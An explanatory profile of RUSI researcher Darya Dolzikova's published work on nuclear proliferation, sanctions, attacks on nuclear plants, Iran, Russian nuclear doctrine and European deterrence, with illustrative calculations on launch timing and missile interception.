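# Darya Dolzikova on AI, emerging technology and nuclear decision-making

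## Who Darya Dolzikova is and what the published work covers

Darya Dolzikova is a Senior Research Fellow in the Proliferation and Nuclear Policy programme of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons and of the materials and knowledge needed to make them. Dolzikova writes about how states acquire nuclear technology, how other states try to stop them, what happens when armies fight around nuclear sites and, more recently, how nuclear powers deter one another.

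Darya Dolzikova's staff profile at RUSI lists the Iranian nuclear programme and military threats to nuclear facilities as her particular areas of expertise, followed by wider proliferation trends, sanctions and Russia's role in nuclear supply chains. Her European Leadership Network profile adds nuclear deterrence, Britain's own deterrent and Russian nuclear thinking. Neither profile mentions AI, and none of her known publications is mainly about it. Her work bears on AI and nuclear risk only indirectly, by analysing how other technologies, chiefly precise long-range missiles and missile defences, change what nuclear-armed governments fear and decide.

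Before joining RUSI, Dolzikova managed government relations and policy development at Canada's national aerospace industry association. She also worked in due diligence (background checks on companies and their partners) and on defence issues in Canada's Parliament. She holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University and a bachelor's in international studies and modern languages from the University of Ottawa. RUSI (2021) listed her as a Research Analyst in the brochure for its 2020 nuclear policy conference. She was a Research Fellow by June 2024, when the Financial Times quoted her in *How Russia is using nuclear power to win global influence* (2024), and has since become a Senior Research Fellow.

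### Sanctions, uranium and reactors in war zones

In her early work at RUSI, Dolzikova studied the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea and how states finance nuclear weapons, according to *Darya Dolzikova*, a profile from ACAMS, a professional association for financial-crime specialists. She also advised governments and banks on their exposure to this financing. Later, *Profiting From Proliferation* (Salisbury and Dolzikova, 2023) assessed how likely North Korea was to export missile and nuclear technology, which kinds it might offer and who might buy them.

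Russia's civil nuclear industry presented a different sanctions problem because Western governments had mostly not sanctioned it. NSI's *Russia's Role in Global Nuclear Supply Chains* (2023) summarises a September 2023 talk on this problem. Dolzikova's *Power Plays* (RUSI, 2024) then traced the trade in enriched uranium, which is used to make reactor fuel, through four case studies. The first is China, where rising imports from Russia may have freed Chinese uranium for export, including to the United States. A buyer can therefore avoid Russian uranium and still help Russia sell it. The second and third cases concern France, whose purchases from Russia had grown, and a French-owned fuel plant in Germany. The fourth covers a proposed American import ban, which Dolzikova expected to have limited effect.

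Trade records clearly show the growth in French imports, but Dolzikova could not establish exactly where the extra uranium went or confirm the extent of deliveries to Germany through third countries. She stressed that most of the trade was legal. She recommended that many countries adopt restrictions together and that Western countries add capacity to replace the Russian supply.

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Chornobyl site in February 2022 and days later attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant, the first time an army had directly targeted a working nuclear power station. Dolzikova and Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, examined the risks in RUSI's *Dangerous Targets* (2023). They thought a loss of cooling water or electricity, or a mistake by staff, was more likely to cause a disaster than a shell breaking open a reactor. Such an accident could be closer to Fukushima in 2011 than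 to Chornobyl in 1986. They worried more about a direct hit on spent fuel pools than on reactors, because the pools are not built to the same strength. The paper's recommendations include a one-kilometre demilitarised zone around nuclear plants and regular reports on the water level in Ukraine's Kakhovka Reservoir, which supplied cooling water to Zaporizhzhia. The reservoir drained after its dam gave way less than six weeks after the paper was published.

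Dolzikova (2025), in *Nuclear facilities as targets of military attack*, widened the question to why any state would attack a nuclear facility. RUSI's summary of the paper lists five situations. A state may want to stop a rival's weapons programme, cut off electricity, contaminate ground to make it hard for an enemy army to cross, or frighten an opponent into backing down. The site may also lie in the path of an advance. Dolzikova doubted that several of these work as strategies. Past strikes on weapons programmes had shown serious limits. Contamination seldom stops an army with protective equipment, and the attacker cannot control where the contamination drifts.

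Fear is the motive that matters most for nuclear decisions. Dolzikova suggested that a government might treat the threat of a radioactive release as a "half-step" between conventional weapons and a nuclear attack, even though the two differ greatly in their effects and in the taboo they break. She returned to such threats in *Reducing the Coercive Salience of Military Threats Against Civilian Nuclear Infrastructure* (2026), a chapter for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. There she placed Ukraine alongside earlier cases, including Iraqi strikes on Iran's Bushehr plant and Israeli attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria.

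Dolzikova's RUSI profile lists two further studies under "Additional publications", but she is not among the six authors of the first or the seven of the second. Neither study's acknowledgements name her, and there is no public record of what she contributed, if anything. For *Silicon Lifeline*, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues (2022) took apart or inspected 27 Russian military systems from the war in Ukraine and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. In *The Orlan Complex*, Byrne, Watling and colleagues (2022) traced the suppliers of the Orlan-10, a Russian drone that spots targets for artillery. Russian guns could respond in as little as three minutes with an Orlan overhead, compared with around 20 minutes without one.

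The attribution matters because the drone study contains a recommendation about AI. Byrne and colleagues urged governments to use AI in enforcing sanctions, for instance to match company names across records, extract text and translate documents. Their advice concerns customs data and front companies and has no bearing on nuclear command.

### From sensor to order

Dolzikova writes about deterrence for readers who already know its terms, which an example with two imaginary states, A and B, can illustrate. Each state has 100 land-based nuclear missiles with one warhead apiece. The figures that follow are invented, except for the flight time, which is roughly that of a real intercontinental missile.

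Suppose A fires at B and the missiles need 30 minutes to arrive. B's satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or two. Officers at a warning centre check for a fault and wait for ground radars, which cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon, say at minute 15. By minute 18 the officers have B's leader on a secure line. Missile crews need five minutes to receive an order, check its codes and launch. To be safe, the order has to go out by minute 25, so the leader has seven minutes to decide.

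Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers that whole chain of people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, nuclear use. B wants its missiles to launch whenever the leader orders it and never otherwise. These two aims conflict: one more check of the radar data lowers the risk of acting on a false alarm, but it may also use up two of the seven minutes.

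A's likeliest reason to shoot first is counterforce, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Say the strike destroys 90 of B's missiles. Ten remain, B fires them, and A's missile defences stop 60% of them:

100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 warheads arriving.

If four warheads on A's cities would be unacceptable to A's leader, B has assured retaliation, or a secure second strike, meaning it can absorb any first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This position can be fragile. If A improves its aim and destroys 95 missiles instead of 90, only two warheads arrive, so a gain of five percentage points halves B's retaliation. The calculation also assumes that B's launch order gets through. If A's first missiles kill B's leader or cut the links to the crews, the surviving missiles may never be launched.

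B could escape this arithmetic by using its seven minutes to launch on warning, which means firing all 100 missiles after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. However, B's leader would be starting a nuclear war based on sensor readings, with no explosion yet to confirm them and no way to recall a ballistic missile. Hiding some of the missiles in submarines is slower and more expensive, but it lets the leader wait.

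Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use, and it can happen without either side wanting it. Suppose countries A and B are fighting a conventional war over a border province, and A bombs one of B's radars to clear a path for its aircraft. If the same radar also watches for nuclear missiles, B has lost part of its warning system and cannot tell whether A is preparing a counterforce strike, so launching early looks more attractive to B than it did before.

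Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. A and B have it as long as each is confident that it could survive an attack and retaliate. Once A can destroy 95 missiles, stability begins to weaken. In a crisis, B is tempted to fire early, and A, expecting that, is tempted to fire even earlier. In peacetime, B would need 200 missiles to restore the four arriving warheads it had before.

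### Iran and the newer work on deterrence

Dolzikova has applied these ideas to Iran, which does not yet have the bomb. In *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (RUSI, 2025), she and Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, argued that the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 had probably given Tehran more reason to want one. Iran had relied on allied armed groups abroad, on missiles, and perhaps on merely being close to a weapon, but none of these had prevented the attacks.

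Dolzikova and Savill distinguished between having a warhead and having a credible deterrent. They considered a hypothetical arsenal of nine or ten weapons, roughly what Iran's unaccounted-for enriched uranium might yield, and judged that Israel and probably the United States would target it at once. They wrote that Iran would not need to match Israel's estimated 90 warheads, but would need an arsenal large and dispersed enough to make an attacker doubt that a first strike could succeed, and that foreign intelligence services would almost certainly notice the effort to build one.

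How much doubt is enough is debatable. With the invented figures for A and B, each weapon has a 4% chance of surviving the strike and getting past the defences. If the weapons' fates are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of ten arrives. Many leaders would find that frightening, but an attacker in Israel's position would also be thinking about the larger arsenal to come, and might prefer to take the risk now. This is why the period just after a state gets its first weapon looks so dangerous, and Dolzikova and Savill seem to be right about that.

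Dolzikova and Savill also listed what Iran would need besides warheads. Its air defences had failed, and it lacked strong conventional options for hitting back short of nuclear use. North Korea, by comparison, had massed artillery within range of Seoul long before it had a usable nuclear force. Iran would also need something like an NC3 system, with someone to hold the weapons and someone, probably the Supreme Leader, to authorise their use. They noted that Tehran might separate its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones, which would make the firing chain more resilient and harder for an enemy to assess.

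When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, both authors warned in RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) against expecting regime change to resolve the nuclear issue. Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah and continued after his overthrow. In *The Nuclear Question*, Dolzikova later criticised the memorandum that Washington and Tehran drew up. The memorandum gave negotiators sixty days to reach a final agreement and required Iran to keep its programme at the "status quo", although inspectors had not yet established what remained after the bombing.

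Dolzikova's work on deterrence among the established nuclear powers is more recent. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) studied Russian strategy in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, and a 2026 paper by Dolzikova covered deterrence in Europe. She has also written shorter commentaries on current events. In RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, published in September 2026, she and Sidharth Kaushal opposed direct German funding of Britain's nuclear force and favoured closer military cooperation instead. The next month she wrote RUSI's *Operation Rummy*, on the first joint Franco-British nuclear air exercise, in which British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated long-range nuclear strike. Dolzikova considered Britain's role more than symbolic, because a country that escorted such a strike in a real war would make itself a target for retaliation.

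## How precision strike and missile defence affect Russian nuclear decisions

Dolzikova's main work on deterrence between the large nuclear powers is *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, an August 2025 paper credited to "Sidharth Kaushal with Darya Dolzikova". They argue that two kinds of technology are narrowing Russia's nuclear choices. Accurate American nuclear and conventional missiles make Moscow fear a first strike that would cripple its arsenal. Air and missile defences in Europe make it harder for Russia to limit a nuclear strike to one or two weapons. If both trends continue, Russia may have only large and desperate nuclear options left.

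The Russia Strategic Initiative of US European Command funded the paper, which concludes that Western missiles and air defences can restrain Moscow. That conclusion suits a military command that fields both, though the funding is no reason to dismiss the paper.

The two authors drew on Russian doctrine, speeches by commanders, interviews with former American officials and ten years of articles in three Russian military journals. Because Russians have published little about what their missile campaign in Ukraine taught them, the authors inferred the likely lessons by comparing what Russian planners expected before the war with what happened. They admit that this is "a fraught process" and describe it as a hoop test, which can rule out a hypothesis but cannot prove one.

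### Why a limited strike needs a secure arsenal behind it

Substrategic nuclear weapons are meant for limited use within a region rather than a full-scale attack on an opponent's homeland. Russia has far more of them than the United States. It came to value them in the 1990s, when its army was suddenly weaker than NATO's, and it dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

By 2010 Russian doctrine included "dosing", which means inflicting measured damage to coerce an opponent without provoking all-out war. The right dose depends on how much damage a particular opponent will tolerate, which may be much less than the amount needed to wreck that country. In a local war with one neighbour, Russia would use only conventional missiles. In a regional war with NATO, it might fire them in large numbers, then detonate a nuclear weapon as a demonstration or use a few against military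 forces. It would use nuclear weapons on a mass scale only later, if at all.

Suppose Russia destroys one airbase with a nuclear weapon and then pauses to let NATO reconsider. The pause helps Russia only if the United States also prefers to wait. If American leaders believed they could destroy most of Russia's arsenal in one blow, they would be tempted to strike at once, because waiting would give Russia time to scatter its missiles or launch them. Russia would expect this and could not risk even the first small step, since taking a few warheads out of storage might set off the attack it feared. General Andrei Sterlin, a senior planner on the Russian General Staff, called strategic stability the "substructure" on which coercion at lower levels rests.

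An attacker could undermine Russia's nuclear deterrent without destroying every warhead. American planners in the Cold War estimated that 400 warheads arriving on Soviet territory would do unacceptable damage, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown later lowered the figure to 200. Russian definitions are similar, according to Kaushal and Dolzikova. If Russia could no longer count on delivering that many, it would have lost assured retaliation, even with dozens of warheads left. It would have to hope that the prospect of a few explosions was enough to deter an attack.

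### What changed after 2017

Russian officers had worried about a disarming strike since the early 2000s, when the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences. According to the paper, several American decisions between 2017 and 2020 made the worry acute.

The first Trump administration put the W76-2, a small nuclear warhead of about five kilotons, on submarine missiles so that the United States could respond to a limited Russian strike with a limited one of its own. But the same type of missile also carries much larger warheads, so Russian officers watching one approach could not tell a limited response from the start of an all-out attack.

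In 2019 the United States also finished fitting a new fuze to the W76-1, a more powerful submarine warhead. A warhead that flies slightly too far normally lands beyond a missile silo and may leave it intact. The new fuze detonates the warhead earlier, above the silo, where the blast can still crush the silo. About 400 American submarine warheads could already destroy such hardened targets, and the fuze could add around 800 more.

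The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the same year lifted a ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles. From eastern Germany, a ballistic missile or a hypersonic glide vehicle (a fast weapon that manoeuvres through the atmosphere) could reach Moscow in about five minutes. A. G. Semyonov, a former commander of Russia's air and space missile forces, has said that Russian command and control would need at least seven minutes to respond. The leader in the earlier example of A and B had seven minutes left after the warning centre finished its work, whereas here the whole process, including the warning centre's work, would have to fit into seven minutes or less.

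Even if conventional missiles cannot destroy a single silo, they could delay Russia's order to launch by hitting a radar or a command post near Moscow. Nuclear missiles following behind would then have more time to reach the silos. Russia's slowest backup route for a launch order, a system called Perimeter, took 40 minutes in the early 2000s, and even ten minutes would probably be too long.

Russian fears of precision strike seem to exceed what the weapons can do. Kaushal and Dolzikova calculate that Dark Eagle, an American glide vehicle, might penetrate only 15 metres of concrete, while Russian silos typically have 30 metres around them. An older estimate of 40 metres assumed a warhead more than four times as heavy. Yet Russian officials have repeatedly told Americans that such weapons threaten the silos. Their paper does not discuss AI. Its closest reference is a report that Chinese military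 officials, in unofficial talks, listed growing processing power among the things helping the United States target Russian nuclear forces.

Russia's 2020 revision of its published nuclear doctrine dropped the language about flexible use and put new emphasis on the launch of any ballistic missile against Russia as grounds for a nuclear response. The authors interpret this as a hair-trigger posture meant to deter American missiles. The drawback, they point out, is that Moscow cannot tell NATO both that a nuclear exchange would be uncontrollable and that Russia could keep its own first strike small.

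Sergey Karaganov, Dmitri Trenin and Admiral Sergei Avakyants, three well-known Russian advocates of a tougher nuclear policy, criticised what they saw as a return to the Cold War habit of threatening only massive retaliation. Their proposals may be weak evidence of Kremlin policy, but Avakyants had until recently commanded the Pacific Fleet and seen classified plans, so his description of existing policy is some of the best evidence in the paper.

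### Ukraine and the difficulty of dosing

Before 2022, Russian estimates of how many missiles it takes to shut down an airbase were low. Konstantin Sivkov, formerly of the General Staff, suggested about 18 for a large war, allowing for air defences. In the first days of the invasion, Russia fired six to eight cruise missiles at Ukraine's Ozerne base and five at Starokostiantyniv, but destroyed little of the Ukrainian air force.

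Air defences then increased the number of missiles Russia needs for each target. Ukraine's armed forces claim to have shot down about 67% of Russia's main cruise missiles, the Kh-101 and the Kalibr. If two in three fail to arrive, Russia needs three times as many for the same effect. A former General Staff officer had estimated that suppressing NATO's air forces would take a minimum of around 500 cruise missiles. Tripling that gives 1,500, more than the roughly 1,300 that Russia's navy and air force together had in 2020. This calculation may overstate the shortfall, since the original estimate probably allowed for some losses and Russia has increased production.

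The interception figures come from one side in a war, and Kaushal and Dolzikova warn against relying on them too heavily. The rates also vary a lot by weapon. Ukraine claimed to have intercepted only 25% of Kinzhals, which are much faster missiles, although several Kinzhal strikes took place before Patriot interceptors reached Ukraine.

Nuclear planners face a different difficulty, which the following illustration shows. It is not the authors' own. Assume that each missile has a 70% chance of interception and that the fate of one has no bearing on the others. One missile gets through 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* missiles arrives is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and for nine missiles:

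1 − 0.7⁹ = 1 − 0.04 = 96%.

| Nuclear missiles fired | At least one arrives | Two or more arrive | Three or more arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 9 | 96% | 80% | 54% |

A commander who wants to be nearly sure of getting one nuclear explosion has to fire nine nuclear missiles, and more than half the time three or more will explode. NATO would also see nine missiles coming and have to decide what they meant before any had landed. Firing them one at a time until one arrives avoids the extra explosions, but it gives up surprise, and every new launch looks like another nuclear attack.

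Defences in Europe would be less predictable than those in the table. An attacker might use up the interceptors by sending drones and conventional missiles ahead of a single nuclear one. Russia could also choose one of NATO's many undefended targets. The authors accept that Europe's air defences are thin and that the problem is not yet acute for Moscow. They describe what would happen if those defences improved.

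### Larger, earlier and harder to stop

Early in a war with NATO, Russia would want to destroy the missile launchers and ships that threaten its nuclear forces. It has too few conventional missiles to do this, and they have trouble hitting moving targets. Nuclear weapons don't need to be as accurate, since a nuclear-armed cruise missile can damage a ship's hull by exploding about three kilometres away.

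Russia would also be losing its own launchers. One 2019 assessment counted roughly 138 platforms, many of them ships and bombers, that could fire its longer-range land-attack weapons. The Black Sea Fleet has lost a third of its ships in the present war. The longer the fighting stays conventional, the fewer substrategic weapons Russia can deliver, so if it does use nuclear weapons, it has reasons to use them early and to use many at once.

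A country without nuclear weapons can add to this pressure. Ukrainian drones have hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, which resembles the accidental path to escalation in the example of A and B. Russia stated in its 2024 doctrine that it would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

The same facts should make Russia more reluctant to start a war. A president has more reason not to risk a quick land grab if Russia's generals can offer only a strike with dozens of warheads, rather than a small, controlled one, against an opponent that might respond by trying to disarm Russia. But if the president attacks anyway and the war goes badly, the lack of a small nuclear option can make escalation harder to control. Kaushal and Dolzikova call this trade-off the stability–instability paradox.

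Most writers use the term a little differently, usually to mean that when two states are safe from each other's first strikes, each feels freer to fight smaller wars. Sterlin's "substructure" is the same idea from Moscow's point of view, in which a secure arsenal makes lesser forms of pressure possible. Kaushal and Dolzikova consider what happens when Russia loses that security.

They think the trade-off is arguably worth making, and they base their advice to NATO on that view. Much depends on whether Russian leaders would see the danger in advance. There is reason to doubt that they would, because Russian planners wrongly expected five to eight missiles to be enough to disable a Ukrainian airbase.

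### Russia's possible remedies

Oreshnik, a medium-range ballistic missile on a mobile launcher, is Russia's most direct answer to European air defences. Most defensive systems in Europe cannot reach it, so Russia might again need only one warhead per target. Russia fired it at Ukraine in November 2024 and January 2026 and put a battalion on duty in Belarus at the end of 2025, according to the reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*. But Oreshnik shares a booster with an intercontinental missile, so the two probably look alike to American satellites at launch. That is a serious flaw in a weapon for limited strikes, and it helps explain why Russia warned Washington before the first firing.

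Mobile launchers are harder to find than airfields or ships, which could give a Russian leader more time to decide. But they survive best after leaving their bases, and sending them out in a crisis looks like preparation for war. Kaushal has since played down their importance. In RUSI's *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*, which he wrote alone in October 2026, he expects Russia to favour missiles in fixed silos, options for striking early, and weapons against satellites. This forecast is gloomier than the 2025 paper's because silos are easy to find, so a government that relies on them has to launch quickly.

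The S-500, a new Russian air and missile defence system, could protect command posts against submarine-launched missiles on low, fast trajectories. If Russia builds enough S-500s and trusts them, the authors expect it to regain the flexibility it has lost. In The Telegraph's *Russia's air defences could shoot down Britain's nuclear missiles* (2026), Kaushal said it was uncertain whether Russia would stop every submarine-launched missile, and perhaps also whether enough would get through.

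Counterspace weapons, which attack or disrupt satellites, would deprive NATO of the information it needs to find Russian launchers. The most extreme would be a nuclear weapon in orbit. Exploding one could disable the satellites that warn Washington of a missile attack, and neither side could then easily tell a regional war from a global one. Kaushal and Dolzikova would treat the deployment of such a weapon as a sign that Moscow thinks it no longer has any limited options. In November 2026, Cole mentioned German intelligence reports that Russia could place one in space within two months, which the Kremlin denied (*What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, 2026).

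Even a confirmed deployment would be an ambiguous sign. Moscow has long invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible and has treated destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). The Soviet Union was already doing this decades before the American decisions of 2017 to 2020.

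### How well the argument holds up

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) write in *Deterring or Spiralling?* that work on new technology and nuclear weapons is "often both alarmist and unspecific". They note that states can protect their arsenals by building more weapons, hiding or moving them, hardening their shelters, or loosening control over launch. They call the idea of a European first strike quixotic because Russia has so many warheads. But they agree that a government can start an arms race or a crisis because it wrongly believes its rival is preparing to attack.

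Kaushal and Dolzikova's argument is mostly about what Russia believes, so it would hold even if the American first-strike capability were imaginary. They are not quite consistent about whether it is real. In an early chapter they call it "perceived (but arguably not real)", but in the last they describe American weapons as presenting Russia with a "credible" one. The difference matters because inspections or talks might calm a mistaken fear but would do much less to calm a well-founded one.

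Their evidence that Russia fears a disarming American attack is decent but indirect. They report that journal articles about such an attack increased sharply after 2020, but they don't give counts. Officers who write about the danger of American missiles may also be defending their budgets. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, has rejected the idea that anyone could disarm Russia this way. The authors reply that he still seems to think the Americans are trying.

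The 2020 turning point is more doubtful. A deleted phrase about flexibility can be interpreted in several ways. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation judged in *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?* that the changes of 2010 and 2020 "seemed relatively benign" and found those announced in 2024 more meaningful. Kaushal and Dolzikova place the turning point in 2020 and see the 2024 changes as a continuation. Experts also disagree about 2024. The French institute Ifri notes that some play down the new doctrine while others see Karaganov's influence in it.

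Russia's behaviour in the war in Ukraine is a further reason for caution. Putin announced a "special regime" for nuclear forces at the start of the invasion, but their operations did not change, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. Ukraine later crossed several of Moscow's declared red lines without triggering nuclear escalation. So Russia can make nuclear threats without raising its alert level, at least while NATO is not attacking it. The war cannot show whether the paper's darker predictions are right, because they concern a direct war with NATO.

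In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, the Russian analyst Stefanovich (2025) argues that no new technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on how states use it. Conventional hypersonic missiles, for instance, may delay nuclear use by giving a government a non-nuclear option. Kaushal and Dolzikova likewise write that Russia's growing missile stocks might lead it to rely more on conventional weapons if European defences do not improve. The case for earlier and larger nuclear use therefore holds for a regional war against a well-defended NATO but is weak in other scenarios.

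### New START and American missile defence

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped deployed warheads at 1,550, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). In BBC News' *Fears of new arms race as US-Russia nuclear weapons treaty expires*, Dolzikova called the expiry "concerning" because there were "drivers on both sides to expand their strategic capabilities". She said Russia appeared to have "some concerns about their ability to penetrate US air defences".

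The BBC then added, in its own words, that President Trump's plan for a "Golden Dome" to protect North America from long-range weapons had increased those concerns. It also described Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo and nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile as ways round such defences. Dolzikova mentions none of the three in her quoted remarks, but she did say that growing military capabilities would "only make it harder" to agree a new treaty.

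She and Kaushal gave a fuller explanation in RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), published the day the treaty expired. Moscow worries that American defences could stop whatever warheads survived a first strike, which would be much easier than stopping a full attack. To illustrate with invented figures, if Russia fired all 1,550 warheads, a shield would have to stop 1,350 to reduce the number arriving to Harold Brown's 200. If a first strike had already destroyed 80%, only 310 would remain, and the shield would have to stop 110.

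One Russian answer is Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile that can carry up to fifteen warheads, compared with ten on its predecessor. Dolzikova and Kaushal did not expect a rapid build-up by either side, because Sarmat had failed tests and the new American missile was 81% over budget. Loading more warheads onto existing missiles would be quicker. By November 2026, satellite images suggested that Russia was preparing Sarmat for duty despite the failures, according to an analysis reported in *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026).

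## Managing escalation and reducing nuclear risk in Europe

If Russia's nuclear choices are narrowing, European governments have to decide how much pressure to put on Moscow. In *Nuclear Deterrence in Shifting Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*, published by RUSI on 29 January 2026, Dolzikova argues that Europe should make Russian planning harder, so that Moscow stops believing it could control what follows a small land grab or a limited nuclear strike on a European member of NATO. She argues that credible deterrence in Europe still depends on American forces, both conventional and nuclear.

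Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office supported the work. Dolzikova drew on a roundtable in Brussels in October 2025, where outside experts and officials from NATO countries spoke on condition that she not attribute their remarks. She also used official documents, including Russian ones, and further talks with specialists. She presents the paper, which was limited in time and scope, as a contribution to a debate rather than a definitive study. It is better evidence of what informed people in NATO capitals think than of how Russia would react.

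### What Europe needs from the United States

Dolzikova's first recommendation is to keep the United States committed to Europe. NATO as a whole is much stronger than Russia in conventional forces, but Russia has more soldiers than the European members and a larger stock of long-range missiles and cheap drones. Europe relies on air power to make up the difference. In a ground war, NATO aircraft would have to destroy the air defences covering a Russian advance, and much of the equipment for this is American. The United States also provides much of Europe's integrated air and missile defence (IAMD), the linked sensors and interceptors that protect an area against aircraft, drones and missiles. Without American help, Russia's advantage on land would matter much more. Dolzikova agrees with experts who warn against overestimating the chance of an invasion, but notes that European governments are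 preparing for one.

The United States offers its European allies extended deterrence, which means threatening nuclear retaliation on their behalf. This threat is hard to make believable because a leader has to risk cities at home to protect an ally's. A large and varied arsenal, including small weapons, helped make the American threat credible. Britain and France together have about 400 deployed warheads to America's 1,670, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Talks Nuclear Weapons After US Delivers Reality Check*, and neither has small ones. Dolzikova told Bloomberg that she did not think a pan-European nuclear deterrent was feasible.

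Analysts disagree about how far Europe can still count on the United States. *Rebuilding the ladder*, a 2026 report from the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, argues that fears of abandonment are exaggerated because the United States has done nothing to suggest it will withdraw its nuclear protection. In RUSI's *Macron Offers a Promising Vision for Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*, from March 2026, Dolzikova and the French analyst Héloïse Fayet accept that the formal commitment stands. But they think American threats against allies' sovereignty and plans to withdraw conventional forces have damaged the trust that the commitment depends on.

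### Making a limited attack hard to plan

Dolzikova and Fayet write that Russia might conceivably launch a limited nuclear strike to save an army that NATO was about to overrun, to keep the United States out of the war, or to force a settlement on its own terms.

Suppose Russia seizes a strip of Estonia and then explodes one nuclear weapon over a NATO airbase. France and the UK could respond with powerful strategic warheads and risk the destruction of their own cities, or they could hold back. Russia might bet that they would hold back.

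Deep precision strike, meaning accurate conventional missiles that can hit targets far behind the front, would give Europe a serious response between those two. Missile defences would make it harder for Russia to judge how many missiles to fire, as in the earlier table of interception odds. They would also make Europe's own threats more credible by letting it absorb more of any retaliation. Countries without nuclear weapons can buy both, and Dolzikova told Bloomberg that advanced non-nuclear weapons were Europe's best move for now. However, a joint early-warning project is at an early stage, and the main European programme for long-range missiles has had delays and other complications.

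In a speech on 2 March 2026, French President Macron announced "forward deterrence", under which France could temporarily send its nuclear-capable aircraft to allied countries in a crisis, with or without nuclear weapons aboard. Russia would probably target those aircraft early, which would bring France into the war. France would still decide alone whether to use a nuclear weapon. Dolzikova told the Kyiv Independent, in remarks that RUSI republished, that Europe can deter Russia without matching its numbers, as long as Russia is unsure that France would hold back.

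Under this approach, uncertainty may also push Russia towards escalation. Kaushal and Dolzikova had argued in 2025 that the same missiles and defences could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons earlier and in larger numbers once a war was going badly. A stronger European defence also makes NATO more likely to overrun a Russian army, one of the situations that worry Dolzikova and Fayet. The policy therefore relies on preventing war. This is probably sensible, since weak defences would invite an attack, but if war breaks out anyway, a lot will depend on how NATO chooses its targets.

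### Joint planning and the offer of German money

The January paper recommends that NATO members plan conventional and nuclear operations together. Dolzikova and Kaushal explained what this could involve in a September 2026 commentary for RUSI. NATO has a Nuclear Planning Group for consulting on nuclear weapons, and its air command plans conventional strikes. A German conventional missile that can reach deep into Russia does not fit clearly under either. Someone has to decide which of these missiles a commander may fire freely and which need a political decision, and how to coordinate strikes with nuclear signals.

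If Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons were firing conventional missiles at German ports, a NATO commander would have an obvious military reason to destroy their base. But Moscow might interpret the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm Russia. Dolzikova and Kaushal propose that NATO avoid targets so important to Russia's nuclear forces that hitting them would be too escalatory. They suggest either a British–German steering group to work out common principles, which NATO could later adopt, or a three-way forum that includes France. French participation would help because France does not take part in the Nuclear Planning Group.

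Dolzikova and Kaushal write that allied targeting already allows for "risk mitigation" but that NATO arguably lacks the organisation for "risk manipulation", which means deliberately using the danger of escalation to put pressure on an opponent. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a promise to spare certain targets would reassure Moscow, while risk manipulation works only if Moscow remains worried about what NATO will do next. A steering group would have to decide how much of each it wanted.

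The commentary responded to a newspaper report in August that Germany might help to pay for Britain's nuclear force. The German government denied that any such talks were taking place. German money would appeal to London because nuclear spending took 18% of the British defence budget in 2024–25, and the Ministry of Defence expected about 20% the following year and possibly 25% later. Dolzikova and Kaushal worried that Germany would expect to be consulted about what it had paid for, and that future German governments and parliaments could disrupt part of the programme, though they did not think Berlin would gain a veto over the use of British weapons. Britain already depends on the United States for its Trident missiles, and German funding would add a second dependence without reducing that one.

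### What Operation Rummy signalled

Operation Rummy, the simulated strike with a British escort, took place on 20 and 21 October 2026. Britain and France had promised closer nuclear cooperation in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, and British officials had watched a French nuclear exercise that December. An analyst quoted in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) calls Rummy "a revolution" for a French force that had operated alone since the 1960s.

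Dolzikova was more careful in her October commentary for RUSI. She welcomed the exercise as a step from political statements to practice, but thought it unclear whether France, which values the self-sufficiency of its deterrent, would rely on foreign escorts in a real nuclear mission. Joint targeting remains unlikely. Even so, the exercise does what the January paper recommends, because Russian planners must now consider that Britain might take part in a French nuclear operation.

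The Royal Air Force may also learn from the French as it prepares to carry nuclear bombs again. Britain is buying 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, but this will not give it an air-launched nuclear weapon of its own, because the bombs will be American and NATO's supreme commander in Europe will command the mission.

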